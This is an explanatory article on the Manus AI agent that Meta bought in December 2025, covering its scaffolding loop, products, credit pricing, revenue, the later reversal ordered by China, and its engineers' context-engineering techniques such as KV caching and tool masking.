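# How the Manus AI agent worked when Meta bought it in December 2025

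## What Manus was and what Meta bought

Manus was an AI agent sold by subscription. A user typed a request into a website or an app, and the agent worked on it alone, on a virtual computer in the cloud, until it had produced a result such as a research report, a spreadsheet or a working website. Butterfly Effect, a startup that later moved from China to Singapore, launched Manus on 6 March 2025. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company.

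Manus' *What we saw in the past three months* describes the company's aim at launch as an agent that could handle any task a person does on a computer. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a launch demonstration in which the company claimed that a user could give the agent a ZIP archive of job applications and some criteria, and it would go through them all and write a ranking of the strongest candidates. The attraction of Manus was that it returned the ranking itself, whereas a chatbot of the time would more typically have offered advice on how to rank applicants.

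### One task, from request to file

For example, the organiser of a swimming club might upload a text file naming twelve public pools to such a system. She might then ask it to find each pool's adult ticket price and Sunday opening hours and put them in a spreadsheet, cheapest first.

The agent's core is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or GPT, on which other products are built. It takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of one. The organiser's request is about 25 tokens long. The model can only write, so it cannot open her file or visit a pool's website by itself. It needs the scaffolding for those actions, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a place to act. Many people in the industry call this software a "harness", as does Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent developer Manus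 raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*.

The scaffolding combines the request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one action, in this case to read the uploaded file. The scaffolding runs that action in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own files, browser and command line. A command that goes wrong there can damage the virtual machine but not the organiser's laptop. The scaffolding then adds the twelve names from the file to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model. The model's next tool call opens the first pool's website.

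This loop makes the system an agent. A model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is done. Nobody has written a program for these twelve pools in advance. If the fourth pool's page fails to load, the error message goes into the record like any other result, and the next tool call may be a web search for the same pool. If the seventh pool publishes its prices only in a PDF, the next call can open it. An ordinary script would stop at either point unless its programmer had planned for the problem.

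A foundation model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding has to send the growing record again each time. Suppose the twelve-row spreadsheet takes forty calls and each step adds 2,000 tokens, a modest amount when the agent is reading web pages. The last call then takes in nearly 80,000 tokens, and all forty together take in about 1.6 million. The record also has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time. A list of several hundred pools could exceed it. Much of the engineering in a product like Manus goes into staying within that limit and keeping the bill down.

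Once the record holds figures for every pool, the model writes a short program that puts them in a sorted table. One tool call runs the program in the sandbox, and another checks that the resulting spreadsheet opens. The model then writes a closing message, which the scaffolding delivers with the spreadsheet attached. If the model mistook a child's price for an adult's on one of the websites, the error won't be apparent from the spreadsheet.

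### Butterfly Effect

Xiao Hong, who also goes by "Red", founded Butterfly Effect in 2022. The company's first product was Monica, a browser extension that put several companies' models, including ChatGPT and Claude, behind a single interface. Monica sold mainly outside China, and according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025), it had more than ten million users by 2024 and was profitable. Xiao's partners in Manus were Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, and Zhang Tao, who led product. Ji had built a web browser called Mammoth at 17 and later a search engine.

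*Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes how Xiao and Ji divided the work. Xiao was less interested in training a foundation model than in turning existing ones into a product people would pay for. Ji had little interest in running an organisation and decided what the product should be. Monica had already followed Xiao's approach, and Manus extended it from answering questions to doing work. In 2024, according to Deutscher, the company raised $10 million and turned to the product that became Manus (Latin for "hand"). Xiao later summed up the founding idea in the opening line of Manus' *The First Annual Letter*: "AI shouldn't just think, it should also do."

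The company announced Manus on X on 5 March 2025 and opened it the next day to people with an invitation code. An English-language demonstration video spread overnight. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had unsettled world markets just over a month earlier, and the Chinese technology press was looking for a successor. Resellers asked tens of thousands of yuan for a code, 宋 reports, and while some people spoke of a "ChatGPT moment" for agents, others dismissed Manus as a well-marketed wrapper around other companies' models. In a story that Fortune (2025) carried five days after the launch, Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried Manus, told reporters that it was "actually a half-finished product". Chen was describing the service in its first week, and the company rebuilt much of it by the end of the year.

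In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. The US Treasury then reviewed the deal under its restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI. In May the three founders moved to Singapore, and The Decoder reports that the company had shut its China team by July. The team had about 120 people, according to 宋, and only about 40 core staff stayed with the company. Manus also opened offices in San Mateo, California, and in Tokyo.

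Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, ran the agent, so on paper an American buyer was acquiring a Singaporean business. Lawyers discussed this point after China intervened, as in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Journalists have never agreed on the company's nationality. The Associated Press called Manus Singapore-based "with some Chinese roots" at the time of the sale, and Deutscher still called it a Chinese startup in October 2026.

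### The version on sale in December 2025

Manus introduced version 1.5 on 16 October 2025, with a rebuilt engine and a cheaper variant called Lite. Version 1.6 followed on 15 December and added a stronger agent called Max, tools for building mobile apps and a canvas for editing images. Meta announced the purchase two weeks later, so 1.6 is the version it bought.

Manus's blog dates version 1.6 to 15 December 2025 and version 2.0 to 28 September 2026. Some reference pages wrongly give the December date for 2.0. Version 2.0 came with new scaffolding, which the company calls Cascade, so descriptions of Cascade don't explain how the product ran at the time of the sale. TMTPost's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦* describes Cascade as a new framework for organising tasks and calling tools.

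Version numbers also don't reflect every change to the product. The company released Browser Operator on 18 November and Projects on 1 December without changing the number, so tests of Manus 1.5 from late October and early December would have been of slightly different products.

### The sale and its reversal

Meta did not disclose the price. People familiar with the deal valued it at more than $2 billion and said the two sides reached agreement in about ten days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). The Wall Street Journal later reported $2.5 billion for the company and another $500 million to retain its employees, according to The Decoder. The reports are compatible, and the $3 billion in some headlines is the sum of the Journal's two amounts.

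Meta planned to keep selling the Manus service and to put general-purpose agents into its consumer and business products, including its assistant, Meta AI. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Manus promised to stay in Singapore and to keep selling subscriptions through its app and website, and Xiao said that the deal would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made".

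Meta bought the agent's scaffolding, a subscription business with millions of users by Manus's count, and the people who had made both. It did not get a new foundation model, since Manus built its agent on top of models from other companies. The Decoder noted that Xiao would report to Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, and not to the laboratory where Meta develops its models, and concluded that Meta saw Manus more as a product than as research. The money for retaining staff fits that reading but suggests that Meta also wanted the team, since a sixth of the total was for keeping it, if the Journal's figures are right.

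宋 takes a harsher view, that the technical framework was fairly easy to copy and that the real asset was having been first in users' minds. 宋 made that judgment in August 2026, after the large AI companies had put agents into their own products. It was less obvious in December 2025, and whether the framework was easy to copy depends on what was in it.

On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, in a short decision reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and formally resumed independent operations on 1 September. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according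 to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

Meta completed its acquisition of Manus in December 2025, although some later reports describe it as planned or attempted. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the deal closed that month and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when China ordered the deal unwound. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) gives the same history and dates the acquisition to 29 December.

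Xiao, Ji and Zhang again lead the company. In October 2026 it raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had reportedly offered. The private equity firm Boyu Capital led the investors. In late November, version 2.0 was still the latest numbered release on the company's blog (Manus, 2026).

### Evidence about a closed product

Manus was proprietary software that ran on rented servers, and subscribers saw only their request, some of the steps and the result. The company disclosed little else. It named no foundation model when it announced versions 1.5 and 1.6, and it backed its claims of improvement with internal benchmarks. The early disclosures about models that Fortune reported came from a post by Ji on X in March 2025, nine months before the sale. Manus's engineers disclosed more in articles and talks, but they chose what to describe, and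 the product kept changing afterwards. Suppliers knew part of the system directly, but they had something to sell. Amazon's *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025), published on 3 December, is good evidence that Manus ran on Amazon's cloud, but it is weak support for the claim that Manus was "the world's first general purpose AI agent". Files that users extracted from the product preserve exact wording, but only from the parts those users reached at the time. Benchmarks measure the finished work, not how the agent produced it. Customers and security researchers watched the agent work, but each saw only a few tasks. A claim about how Manus worked is fairly secure when an engineer's description matches an extracted file or an outsider's observation, but a claim that rests only on a product announcement is unconfirmed.

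## The tasks Manus was sold to do

In principle, a subscriber could ask Manus for almost any work a person does at a computer, which made it hard to sell. Three months after the launch, Manus admitted that many users "didn't know what type of complex task they should assign" to it. The company gave them templates and examples, called Playbooks, and a Chat Mode for small questions. By December 2025, the company mostly advertised particular products, all made by the same agent: research reports, charts, spreadsheets, slide decks, images, websites and mobile apps.

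The company's product and help pages are good evidence of the tasks Manus was sold to do, since customers learned from them what to ask for, but much weaker evidence that the agent did them well. The company kept rewriting its help pages, and some describe features that arrived in 2026, so its dated release posts are a better guide to what was on sale in December 2025.

### Research, data and spreadsheets

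The company counted research among its strongest uses, and gave literature reviews and market analysis as examples. Fortune (2025), reporting the sale, mentioned screening résumés, planning trips and analysing stock portfolios. The user typed a request and attached any relevant files. The agent could search the open web and query outside services that Manus paid for, such as financial data and professional databases. To research a long list of similar items, it could use Wide Research, which ran many agents in parallel.

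A finished report contained the method, findings, charts, recommendations and citations, according to Manus' *Data Analysis & Visualization*. The user could export it as a PDF.

To have data analysed, a user uploaded a table, usually a CSV or Excel file, wrote what they wanted to learn from it and chose a format for the answer. One of the company's examples starts with twelve months of product sales and a request for seasonal patterns, best sellers and opportunities for growth. The agent returns a slide deck with line charts of the seasonal trends, bar charts comparing the products, and recommendations. The user could choose up to five kinds of chart, and could have a dashboard with filters, a report or a web page instead of slides.

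On the same help page, Manus advised against using the feature for specialised statistical modelling or for data that needed a lot of cleaning, and it told users to remove obvious errors before uploading. It also promised "real-time updates" for dashboards, but explained further down, in its answers to common questions, that the feature worked with static files and that users had to rerun the analysis when the data changed.

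Manus could produce spreadsheets as well as work from them. In its post on version 1.6, the company described spreadsheets as a strength of Max, its new top agent, and mentioned financial models, automated reports and tables comparing competitors' features. Its later product page adds formulas, pivot tables and scoring models. Users chose between Max and the other agents when they started a task. Manus made Max available to everyone, including people on the free plan, but did not say in the release post how many more credits it would use.

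### Slides and images

A user could ask for slides in a single sentence or a detailed brief, and could supply existing text, data or a company's PowerPoint template. The agent researched the subject, wrote the slides, made charts and pictures, and added speaker notes. Manus estimated five minutes for a simple deck of ten slides and fifteen for a complex one of forty. The user received the deck as a PowerPoint file, a PDF or an interactive web presentation.

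Manus described the PowerPoint files as fully editable. But in July 2026, when it introduced a new way of making them, it said it had previously built slides in a web format and converted them on export, "which could cause formatting issues". A customer who downloaded a deck in December 2025 may therefore have had to fix its formatting. Manus added slides made with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, on 5 December, and announced on 18 December that users could edit them.

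Design View, the image canvas that came with version 1.6, similarly let users mark one object in a generated picture and write an instruction for that part alone. Without it, a user who disliked an object would ordinarily have to rewrite the prompt and accept a new picture, in which other things might have changed too.

In a worked example that Manus published on 22 December, a designer named Chloe asks for a picture of a bright living room that mixes Japanese and Scandinavian styles. She marks a throw, a plant and a window in the picture and writes a change for each. She also uploads a photograph of a lamp and asks the agent to put it on the table. When she turns the image into a poster, the agent extracts the lettering as text that she can retype. The company claimed that everything else in the picture stayed exactly the same, including the window, even though Chloe had asked for autumn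 leaves there.

Nano Banana Pro produced these images too. Manus named the model here, although its release posts for versions 1.5 and 1.6 had not named the models behind the agent itself.

### Web applications

Web applications were the most elaborate thing Manus offered to make. Suppose the organiser of the swimming club now wants a site where members can reserve lanes. A static page, which is the same for every visitor, can show the timetable but can't take bookings. To take them, she needs a back end, which is a program on a server that handles each request, and a database that keeps the bookings after a member closes the browser. She also needs a login, so that members can cancel only their own bookings, and a host that keeps the site online. Developers often get these parts from several suppliers.

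From version 1.5, in October 2025, Manus provided all of this through one conversation. The user described the site, and the agent wrote the code and set up the server and database. Manus' *Cloud Infrastructure* includes sample requests such as "Create a user registration system with email and password authentication" and one for a contact form that saves entries to the database and emails the owner. Sites could also store uploaded files, such as members' profile pictures. According to Manus' *Access Control*, the owner could require a login for the whole site or only certain sections.

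The application could also have its own AI functions. The release post describes language models and image generation built into the finished site, so the club's site could answer members' questions without the organiser starting a new Manus task each time. The company's example in its December post on version 1.6 was an internal tool that reads uploaded invoices, turns them into editable forms and adds summary statistics.

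Before handing over a site, the agent could open it in its own browser, use it as a visitor would, and try to fix any faults it found. This was an advantage over a chatbot that writes code and leaves the user to find out whether it runs. For the lane bookings, the agent could register as a member, reserve a lane and check that the booking appeared. But if it had misunderstood how the club allocates lanes, the test would pass anyway, because the agent would be checking the site against its own understanding of the request. It could also easily miss a fault that appears only when two members book at the same moment. The company did not disclose how thorough the tests usually were or how many faults they caught.

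Later changes worked much like the first request. The owner could point at part of the live preview and describe what should be different. Because a change in one place can break something elsewhere, Manus kept earlier versions of the application and let the owner restore any of them.

The owner tested the site in the preview window and clicked a button to put it online, according to Manus' *Publishing*. Manus hosted the site, and the owner could make it public, keep it private or restrict it to certain users. The owner could also see visitor numbers, page views and where the traffic came from. In November, Manus published guides to taking payments through Stripe, a payment company, and on 10 December it introduced tools for search engine ranking.

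A site could also have its own web address. According to Manus' *Custom Domains*, someone who already owned a domain received a set of DNS records, the entries that direct a web address to a server, and had to add them at the company where the domain was registered. That isn't difficult, but a beginner could get stuck on it. The company's marketing made the process sound easier. Manus' *Build a website without any coding* promises that an owner can connect a domain "with a single click" and that Manus handles the technical settings automatically.

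The same marketing page promises "no lock-in" because owners could download all of their code. But an owner who left Manus would also have to find a new host, move the data out of the old database and replace any AI functions Manus had supplied. A developer could do this with the code, but Manus was marketing to people who had never needed a developer.

### Mobile apps

Version 1.6 extended this method to phone apps. The user described an app and, in the company's words, Manus would "handle the end-to-end development process". The announcement has far less detail than the one for web applications two months earlier. It does not list which parts of an app Manus could build or describe how the agent tested one.

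It also leaves out how the finished app would reach anyone's phone. When Meta announced the purchase, Manus had offered mobile development for two weeks, and this part of the "end-to-end" process was still missing. On 19 January 2026, Manus introduced app sharing and testing, which it presented as a path to Google's and Apple's app stores.

### Recurring and shared work

Manus could also repeat a task at set times. LatestLY's *Manus AI Launches ‘Scheduled Task’ Feature for Users To Get Personalised Content* (2025) reported the feature on 30 June 2025. The user described the work, the timing and where the result should go. Manus' *Scheduled Tasks* gives the examples of a news summary emailed at seven every weekday morning and a table of competitors saved to Google Drive each Friday.

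Each run in this first version could become a separate new task, as Manus explained in *Introducing Scheduled Tasks 2.0* when it replaced the version in May 2026. The agent might therefore start the Friday table without the previous week's table or the user's corrections to it. Projects, which Manus introduced on 1 December 2025, gave new tasks a common set of instructions and files. The May post presents using these in scheduled runs as part of the upgrade.

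Several people could work on the same task. Manus's help centre dates this feature to 25 August, although the October release post presented it as new. A task's owner could invite up to 49 others, who could all watch the agent and give it instructions. In an example from Manus, the owner asks for a quarterly review, a marketing lead adds a slide on social media and a sales lead asks for larger type on a chart. If two people gave instructions at once, the agent carried them out one after the other.

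Only the owner paid for the work. When the first guest joined, Manus cleared the login cookies in the sandbox, which logged the agent out of any websites the owner had signed in to. Manus said it did this to protect the owner's credentials.

### Plans and credits

Manus charged for work in credits. According to Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?*, the number of credits a task used depended on the tokens the models processed, the time on a virtual machine and any calls to paid outside services. Finished tasks used no more credits, and in December 2025 storing or deploying their output was also free.

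In December, that help page listed a Pro subscription at $20 a month for 4,000 credits, or half a cent each. Monthly credits expired at the end of the billing period. Free users received credits every day, up to 1,500 a month. A later price list from Manus puts the daily amount at 300. At that rate, a free user would reach the monthly limit in five days.

The later list also has a second Pro plan at $40 a month for 8,000 credits, and team plans from $20 a person. TrustRadius' *Manus AI Pricing Plan Options* adds a top level of $200 for 40,000 credits. TrustRadius, a software review site, is not very reliable, as it also says that Manus has no free version. But all three individual plans cost half a cent per credit, so they were probably on sale together in December.

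Prices had fallen considerably during the year. The first paid plans, in March, cost $39 for 3,900 credits and $199 for 19,900, or one cent per credit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Adds Mobile App and Subscription Plans*. By mid-September the cheapest plan was $19, according to Lindy's *Manus AI Pricing* (2025). Lindy, which sells a competing agent, complained that the billing could feel unpredictable.

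Manus' *What are credits?*, which dates from the time of the first plans, gives three examples of how many credits a task used. The last two columns below convert those credits into money at the March and December rates.

| Task | Time | Credits | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of basketball players' scoring efficiency | 15 minutes | 200 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Wedding invitation web page | 25 minutes | 360 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
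| Web app showing daily events in the sky | 80 minutes | 900 | $9.00 | $4.50 |

By these figures, a $20 subscription would buy twenty of the charts a month but only four of the sky apps. The December column is a rough guide at best, because the company had rebuilt the agent by then and the same tasks may well have used a different number of credits.

Customers could not easily know a task's cost in advance. One Manus help article says the agent could not judge or control how many credits it used. But Manus' *How Credits Work*, which describes the 2026 plans, says a dashboard gives estimates before a task starts. The two articles may describe different periods, or one may be wrong.

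Manus promised a full refund when a task failed because of a technical fault on its side. The promise did not mention tasks that finished but produced a bad report. The customer had already spent credits on that report and would spend more if they asked the agent to try again.

### Tokens, virtual computers and revenue

On 17 December 2025, twelve days before the sale, Manus announced that it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created more than 80 million virtual computers since its launch. Its annual recurring revenue, which is the current rate of subscription income extended over a year, had passed $100 million. Usage-based and other revenue brought the total run rate to more than $125 million, or a little over $10 million a month. The company had not earned that much, since it had been selling subscriptions for less than nine months.

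The 80 million computers were sandboxes, which Manus could create and discard with very few computing resources. Amazon said each one started in about 125 milliseconds and needed 5 MiB of memory, so a single server could run thousands. Over the nine months since the launch, Manus created an average of about 280,000 sandboxes a day.

Dividing the tokens by the virtual computers gives an average of roughly 1.8 million tokens per computer. This is not a reliable measure of a typical task, because the company did not publish the number of tasks and the number of virtual computers is a poor substitute. A Wide Research job could use many computers, and Chat Mode may have used tokens without one. The average also covers nine months in which Manus repeatedly changed the agent, and a few very long tasks could pull it well above what most users saw.

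Most of the 1.8 million tokens come from rereading the same record at every step, not from writing. The imaginary spreadsheet of twelve swimming pools took nearly as many tokens.

The revenue figures are better evidence of demand, because people were paying. They also limit how many subscribers Manus could have had. If every subscriber had been on the $20-a-month plan, $100 million a year would mean about 420,000 subscriptions, or around 500,000 if they had all taken the 17% discount for paying annually. Meta referred to "millions of users and businesses" in its announcement, which Fierce Network carried. Most of them must have been using Manus for free, or have tried it and left.

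Manus's revenue probably grew less steadily than the announcements suggest. Amazon reported a run rate of $90 million four months after subscriptions began, around July. Manus said in December that it had grown by more than 20% a month since releasing version 1.5 in mid-October. Working back from $125 million at that rate gives about $87 million in October, slightly less than the July figure. If the two companies were counting the same kinds of revenue, Manus hardly grew between the summer and the release of 1.5, then grew quickly.

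None of these numbers measures how often the agent succeeded. The agent uses tokens whether or not it finishes a job, and a customer who runs a task three times to get one usable spreadsheet adds to the totals for tokens and probably for computers. Usage-based revenue is also ambiguous, since people may buy extra credits because they like the results or because a task used more than they expected. Manus's announcement did not include the share of tasks that users accepted or the share of subscribers who cancelled.

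## How the agent chose each step, as its engineers described it

Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so its engineers adjusted the agent's behavior by changing the text the model read before each step and limiting what it could write in reply. Engineers call this context engineering.

The main account of how the agent chose each step is a post by Manus's chief scientist, Ji, *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), which the company published in July. Ji updated this account in October in an online talk with LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. An unofficial transcript, *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, includes the questions and answers that followed. One answer shows that Manus had by then dropped a technique the July post recommended.

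Ji designed the agent, so the post and the talk are good evidence of how it worked at the time, but much weaker evidence that the techniques helped. Ji mostly gave reasons and experience, and wrote that none of it was "universal truth". In the post, Ji called the method of trial and error by hand "Stochastic Graduate Descent", a pun on stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Manus collected user ratings and ran its own tests, but neither the post nor the talk compares the agent with and without any one technique. Researchers have since tested similar techniques on other agents, mostly in 2026.

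### The loop

Manus worked in the same loop as the agent in the twelve pools example. The model read the record and chose an action, then the scaffolding ran the action in the sandbox, added the result to the record and sent it all back to the model. The record began with the standing instructions and tool definitions, followed by the user's request and then the agent's actions so far, each with its result.

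A typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, according to Ji, and the models read about 100 tokens for every token they wrote. The ratio is so high because the model rereads the record at every step but writes little, such as the line or so needed to open the twelfth pool's website. A chatbot's input and output are much closer in length because it answers after a question or two and its answers are long.

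Both averages date from July 2025. Ji did not say how much tasks varied, but making a chart and building a web application presumably took very different numbers of calls.

### The KV cache

A model's computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two inputs begin with the same 60,000 tokens, the intermediate results for those tokens are the same. The company running the model can store these results after the first call and reuse them in the second. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. Reusing the results makes the reply start sooner, and the customer pays less for the cached tokens.

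Ji thought the most important single measure for an agent in commercial use was the cache hit rate, the share of the input that comes from the cache. The post gives the example of Claude Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which cost $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the tokens were in the cache.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the average for Manus, and that its text starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step. The model reads 10,000 tokens in the first call, 12,000 in the second and 108,000 in the last, for a total of 2.95 million over all 50 calls. At $3 per million, that costs $8.85.

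But only 108,000 of those tokens are new. The model has already processed the other 2.84 million in an earlier call. With caching, the new tokens cost $0.324 and the repeated ones $0.853, or about $1.18 together, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $3.75 per million tokens for cache writes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026. At that rate, the total would be $1.26.

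At the ratio of 100 input tokens to 1 output token, the model would also write about 29,500 tokens, which would cost about $0.44 at Sonnet 4.5's output price of $15 per million. This output would make up 5% of the bill without caching and more than a quarter with caching.

At December's price of half a cent per credit, the $8.85 saving was worth 1,770 credits, nearly half of what a subscriber received for $20 a month. If Manus paid anything like list prices, it could hardly have offered its subscriptions without a cache.

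The model can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs from the old input. It has to recompute that token and everything after it, even if the rest of the text is identical. Most of Ji's rules follow from this.

The start of the input has to stay the same from one call to the next. According to Ji, a common mistake is to begin the standing instructions with the current time to the second. This lets the model tell the user the time, but it changes the input near its start, so every call costs full price.

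The scaffolding adds new text only at the end. If it corrects or shortens an earlier result, it loses the cache from that point on.

The scaffolding also has to write the same content the same way each time. Programs often store a tool call as a list of named fields, and many programming languages do not guarantee their order. If a tool call's address comes before its time limit in one input and after it in the next, the cache treats it as different text, even though the meaning is the same.

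Some providers also require the developer to mark where the cached part ends, and they delete cached text after a while. Lumer and colleagues found that it lasted from five minutes to 24 hours. If an agent waits ten minutes for a program to finish, its next call may therefore cost the full price.

The invented task shows how much the mistakes cost:

| What the model can reuse | Input cost of the invented task |
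|---|---|
| Nothing, for example because the text begins with the exact time | $8.85 |
| Only the 10,000-token opening | $7.53 |
| Everything, except after one change near the beginning halfway through the task | $1.33 |
| Everything | $1.18 |

One change in the middle of a task adds about 16 cents to the cost, so Manus could afford to shorten a long record occasionally, but not at every step.

Later research supports this part of Ji's advice best. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 41 cases, the opening of the text was unstable or the developer had marked the wrong part of it for caching. In thirteen of these, the opening contained a value that changed with each request, such as a timestamp, and in ten it contained the same content written differently each time. Another nine faults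 came from changes to earlier parts of a conversation. The rest involved providers' settings or miscounts of the tokens saved.

Such faults are easy to miss. In 108 of the 120 cases there was no error message, and the agent worked as before but cost more or responded more slowly. One agent rebuilt its standing instructions at every turn, which raised its costs by about 75%. The developers of another, PrivateGPT, solved the timestamp problem by giving the model the date without the time, so the opening changed only once a day.

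Lumer and colleagues measured the savings in more than 500 research sessions with four models. Caching lowered the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model, and by about 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the invented task the saving is 87%. The first token of the reply also arrived 6% to 31% sooner with the best settings for each model. But with GPT-4o, caching the whole text delayed the first token by about 9%, probably because the provider spent time storing search results that no later request used.

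They conclude that developers should cache the standing instructions but not the changing results. That suited their sessions, where the instructions were long and the rest of the record was comparatively short. If the invented task is at all realistic, this would have been poor advice for a typical Manus task, because the record outgrows the opening after a few steps and caching the opening alone saves only 15%.

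### Restricting the choice of tools

In Ji's experience, an agent with many tools picks the wrong one more often, and users who connected their own software to Manus could add hundreds of tools. Manus tried loading tools on demand, to give the model only those that suited the current step, but abandoned the approach.

The tool definitions are near the beginning of the text, so adding or removing one invalidates the cache for nearly everything after it. If a tool is removed, the record still contains earlier calls to it, which may lead the model to call it again or write a call in the wrong format.

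Manus therefore left all the definitions in place and restricted the model's reply. A model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary before each choice. Software can "mask" unwanted tokens by lowering their scores so far that the model cannot choose them.

The names of Manus's tools made it easy to mask whole groups of them. All the browser tools' names began with `browser_`, and all the command-line tools' names began with `shell_`. If the next action had to take place in the browser, the scaffolding could write the start of the model's reply, up to and including `browser_`. The model could then complete the name of any browser tool but could not call a command-line tool. The scaffolding could also require a tool call without specifying which tool, or leave the model free to answer in words.

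A state machine, a program that tracks the stage a process has reached, determined which restriction applied. When a user sent a new message, for example, the agent had to reply before taking another action. The definitions at the start of the text never changed, so the cache remained valid.

By October Manus needed this less. The model had only 10 to 20 basic functions to choose from, Ji said, and it reached everything else through the sandbox's command line or by writing programs. Ji did not mention the state machine in the talk. Manus still used constrained decoding, a form of masking that permits only tokens that fit the required format of a tool call. The agent that Meta bought probably still restricted the model's replies in some way, but perhaps not in the way the July post describes.

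The evidence for this technique is mostly indirect. Lumer and colleagues also recommend a fixed set of tools, for the sake of the cache, but did not measure the effect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem close to the second one Ji described. When a small model, Nemotron-3 30B, lost all its file and search tools and had little more than a command line, it kept calling the missing tools, and 66% of its runs on a set of command-line tasks ended that way. The model knew those tools from its training, whereas Ji was worried about tools in the agent's own record, but the result still shows that calling unavailable tools can end a task.

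The largest model in the same study, Nemotron-3 550B, did slightly better with the command line than with the full set of tools, at a much lower cost. This fits Manus's move towards fewer functions, provided the model is good enough.

### From a to-do list to a planner

In the spring of 2025, people often saw Manus create a file called `todo.md`, list the parts of the task in it, and tick them off one by one. Models tend to make less use of the middle of a long text, and after dozens of steps the user's request is far back. To counter this, the agent kept rewriting the list, which Ji called "reciting". Each rewrite repeated the remaining goals at the end of the text, where the model was more likely to take them into account.

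In the October talk, Ji said that in March or April, updating the list had taken up perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks, and that the latest version of Manus no longer used the list.

A separate agent now managed the plan. The main agent called this planner as it would a tool, and the planner had its own instructions and could run on a different model. Ji also valued it as a second opinion, since an agent that has not done the work may notice what the one doing it has missed. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), a 4 December summary of the talk, adds that the planner should return a structured plan, which goes into the main agent's text only when needed. The summary mixes reporting with advice, so this detail is less certain than the rest.

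The October webinar's account of the planner is the best available description of the product Meta bought. Many articles about Manus still describe the to-do list, because the July post is much better known than the end of the webinar. The agent may have changed again in the two months before the sale, since Ji said in October that Manus had rebuilt it five times since March.

In the invented task, if 17 of the 50 steps only update the list, removing them cuts the model's total input from 2.95 million tokens to 1.39 million. The total falls by more than half, though only about a third of the steps are gone, because each step also lengthens every later input. In practice the saving would have been smaller, since an updated list is usually shorter than a web page and the planner uses tokens too.

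Experiments with other agents suggest that a visible plan helps some models much more than others. Fan and colleagues tested four models on 500 real programming problems, with and without a plan that the model could update. With planning on, the scaffolding put the current plan at the end of each input and kept no old copies in the record.

The plan nearly doubled the success rate of the weakest model, from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without it, that model often stopped before it had changed any code. The two strongest models solved about as many problems with or without the plan, but it lowered their costs by around 30%, mainly because they spent fewer steps checking finished work. For the model in between, the plan raised the cost and did not improve the results.

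*CP-Agent* (2025) reports a less favourable result for a to-do tool, in an agent that wrote programs to find solutions satisfying a set of rules. On easy problems, the tool raised average token use from 15,000 to 44,000 and produced one more success. On hard problems, the agent succeeded in 45 of 60 runs with the tool and 52 without it, although the tool helped with three problems the agent had previously failed to solve. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), researchers repeated the original plan in the text every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 then followed the plan more closely, while the other models followed it about as well as before.

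The findings make Manus's change of mind look reasonable. A plan can keep a weaker model working on a task, but it helps a stronger model less, and the overhead depends on how the scaffolding maintains the plan. These results don't confirm Ji's explanation that the list worked by directing the model's attention. Fan and colleagues' weakest model may have benefited because an unfinished list prompted it to continue.

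The change also fits the way Manus judged its designs. Ji said the company tested a design by keeping the scaffolding fixed and replacing a weaker model with a stronger one. If the agent improved a lot, the design was likely to last, because it could benefit from better models. Ji also said the biggest improvements since the launch had come from removing things.

### Keeping errors in the context

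Ji advised against having the scaffolding delete a failed action from the record before the model tries again. If the fourth pool's website does not load and the scaffolding removes the attempt, the model receives the same text as before and may well open the same page again. If the failed call and the error message remain, the model can take them into account and look for the prices elsewhere. Keeping them also helps with caching, since deleting them would change earlier text.

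Ji also warned in the same post that models imitate the patterns in their context. A record full of mistakes could therefore lead to more mistakes, which is a good argument against Ji's view.

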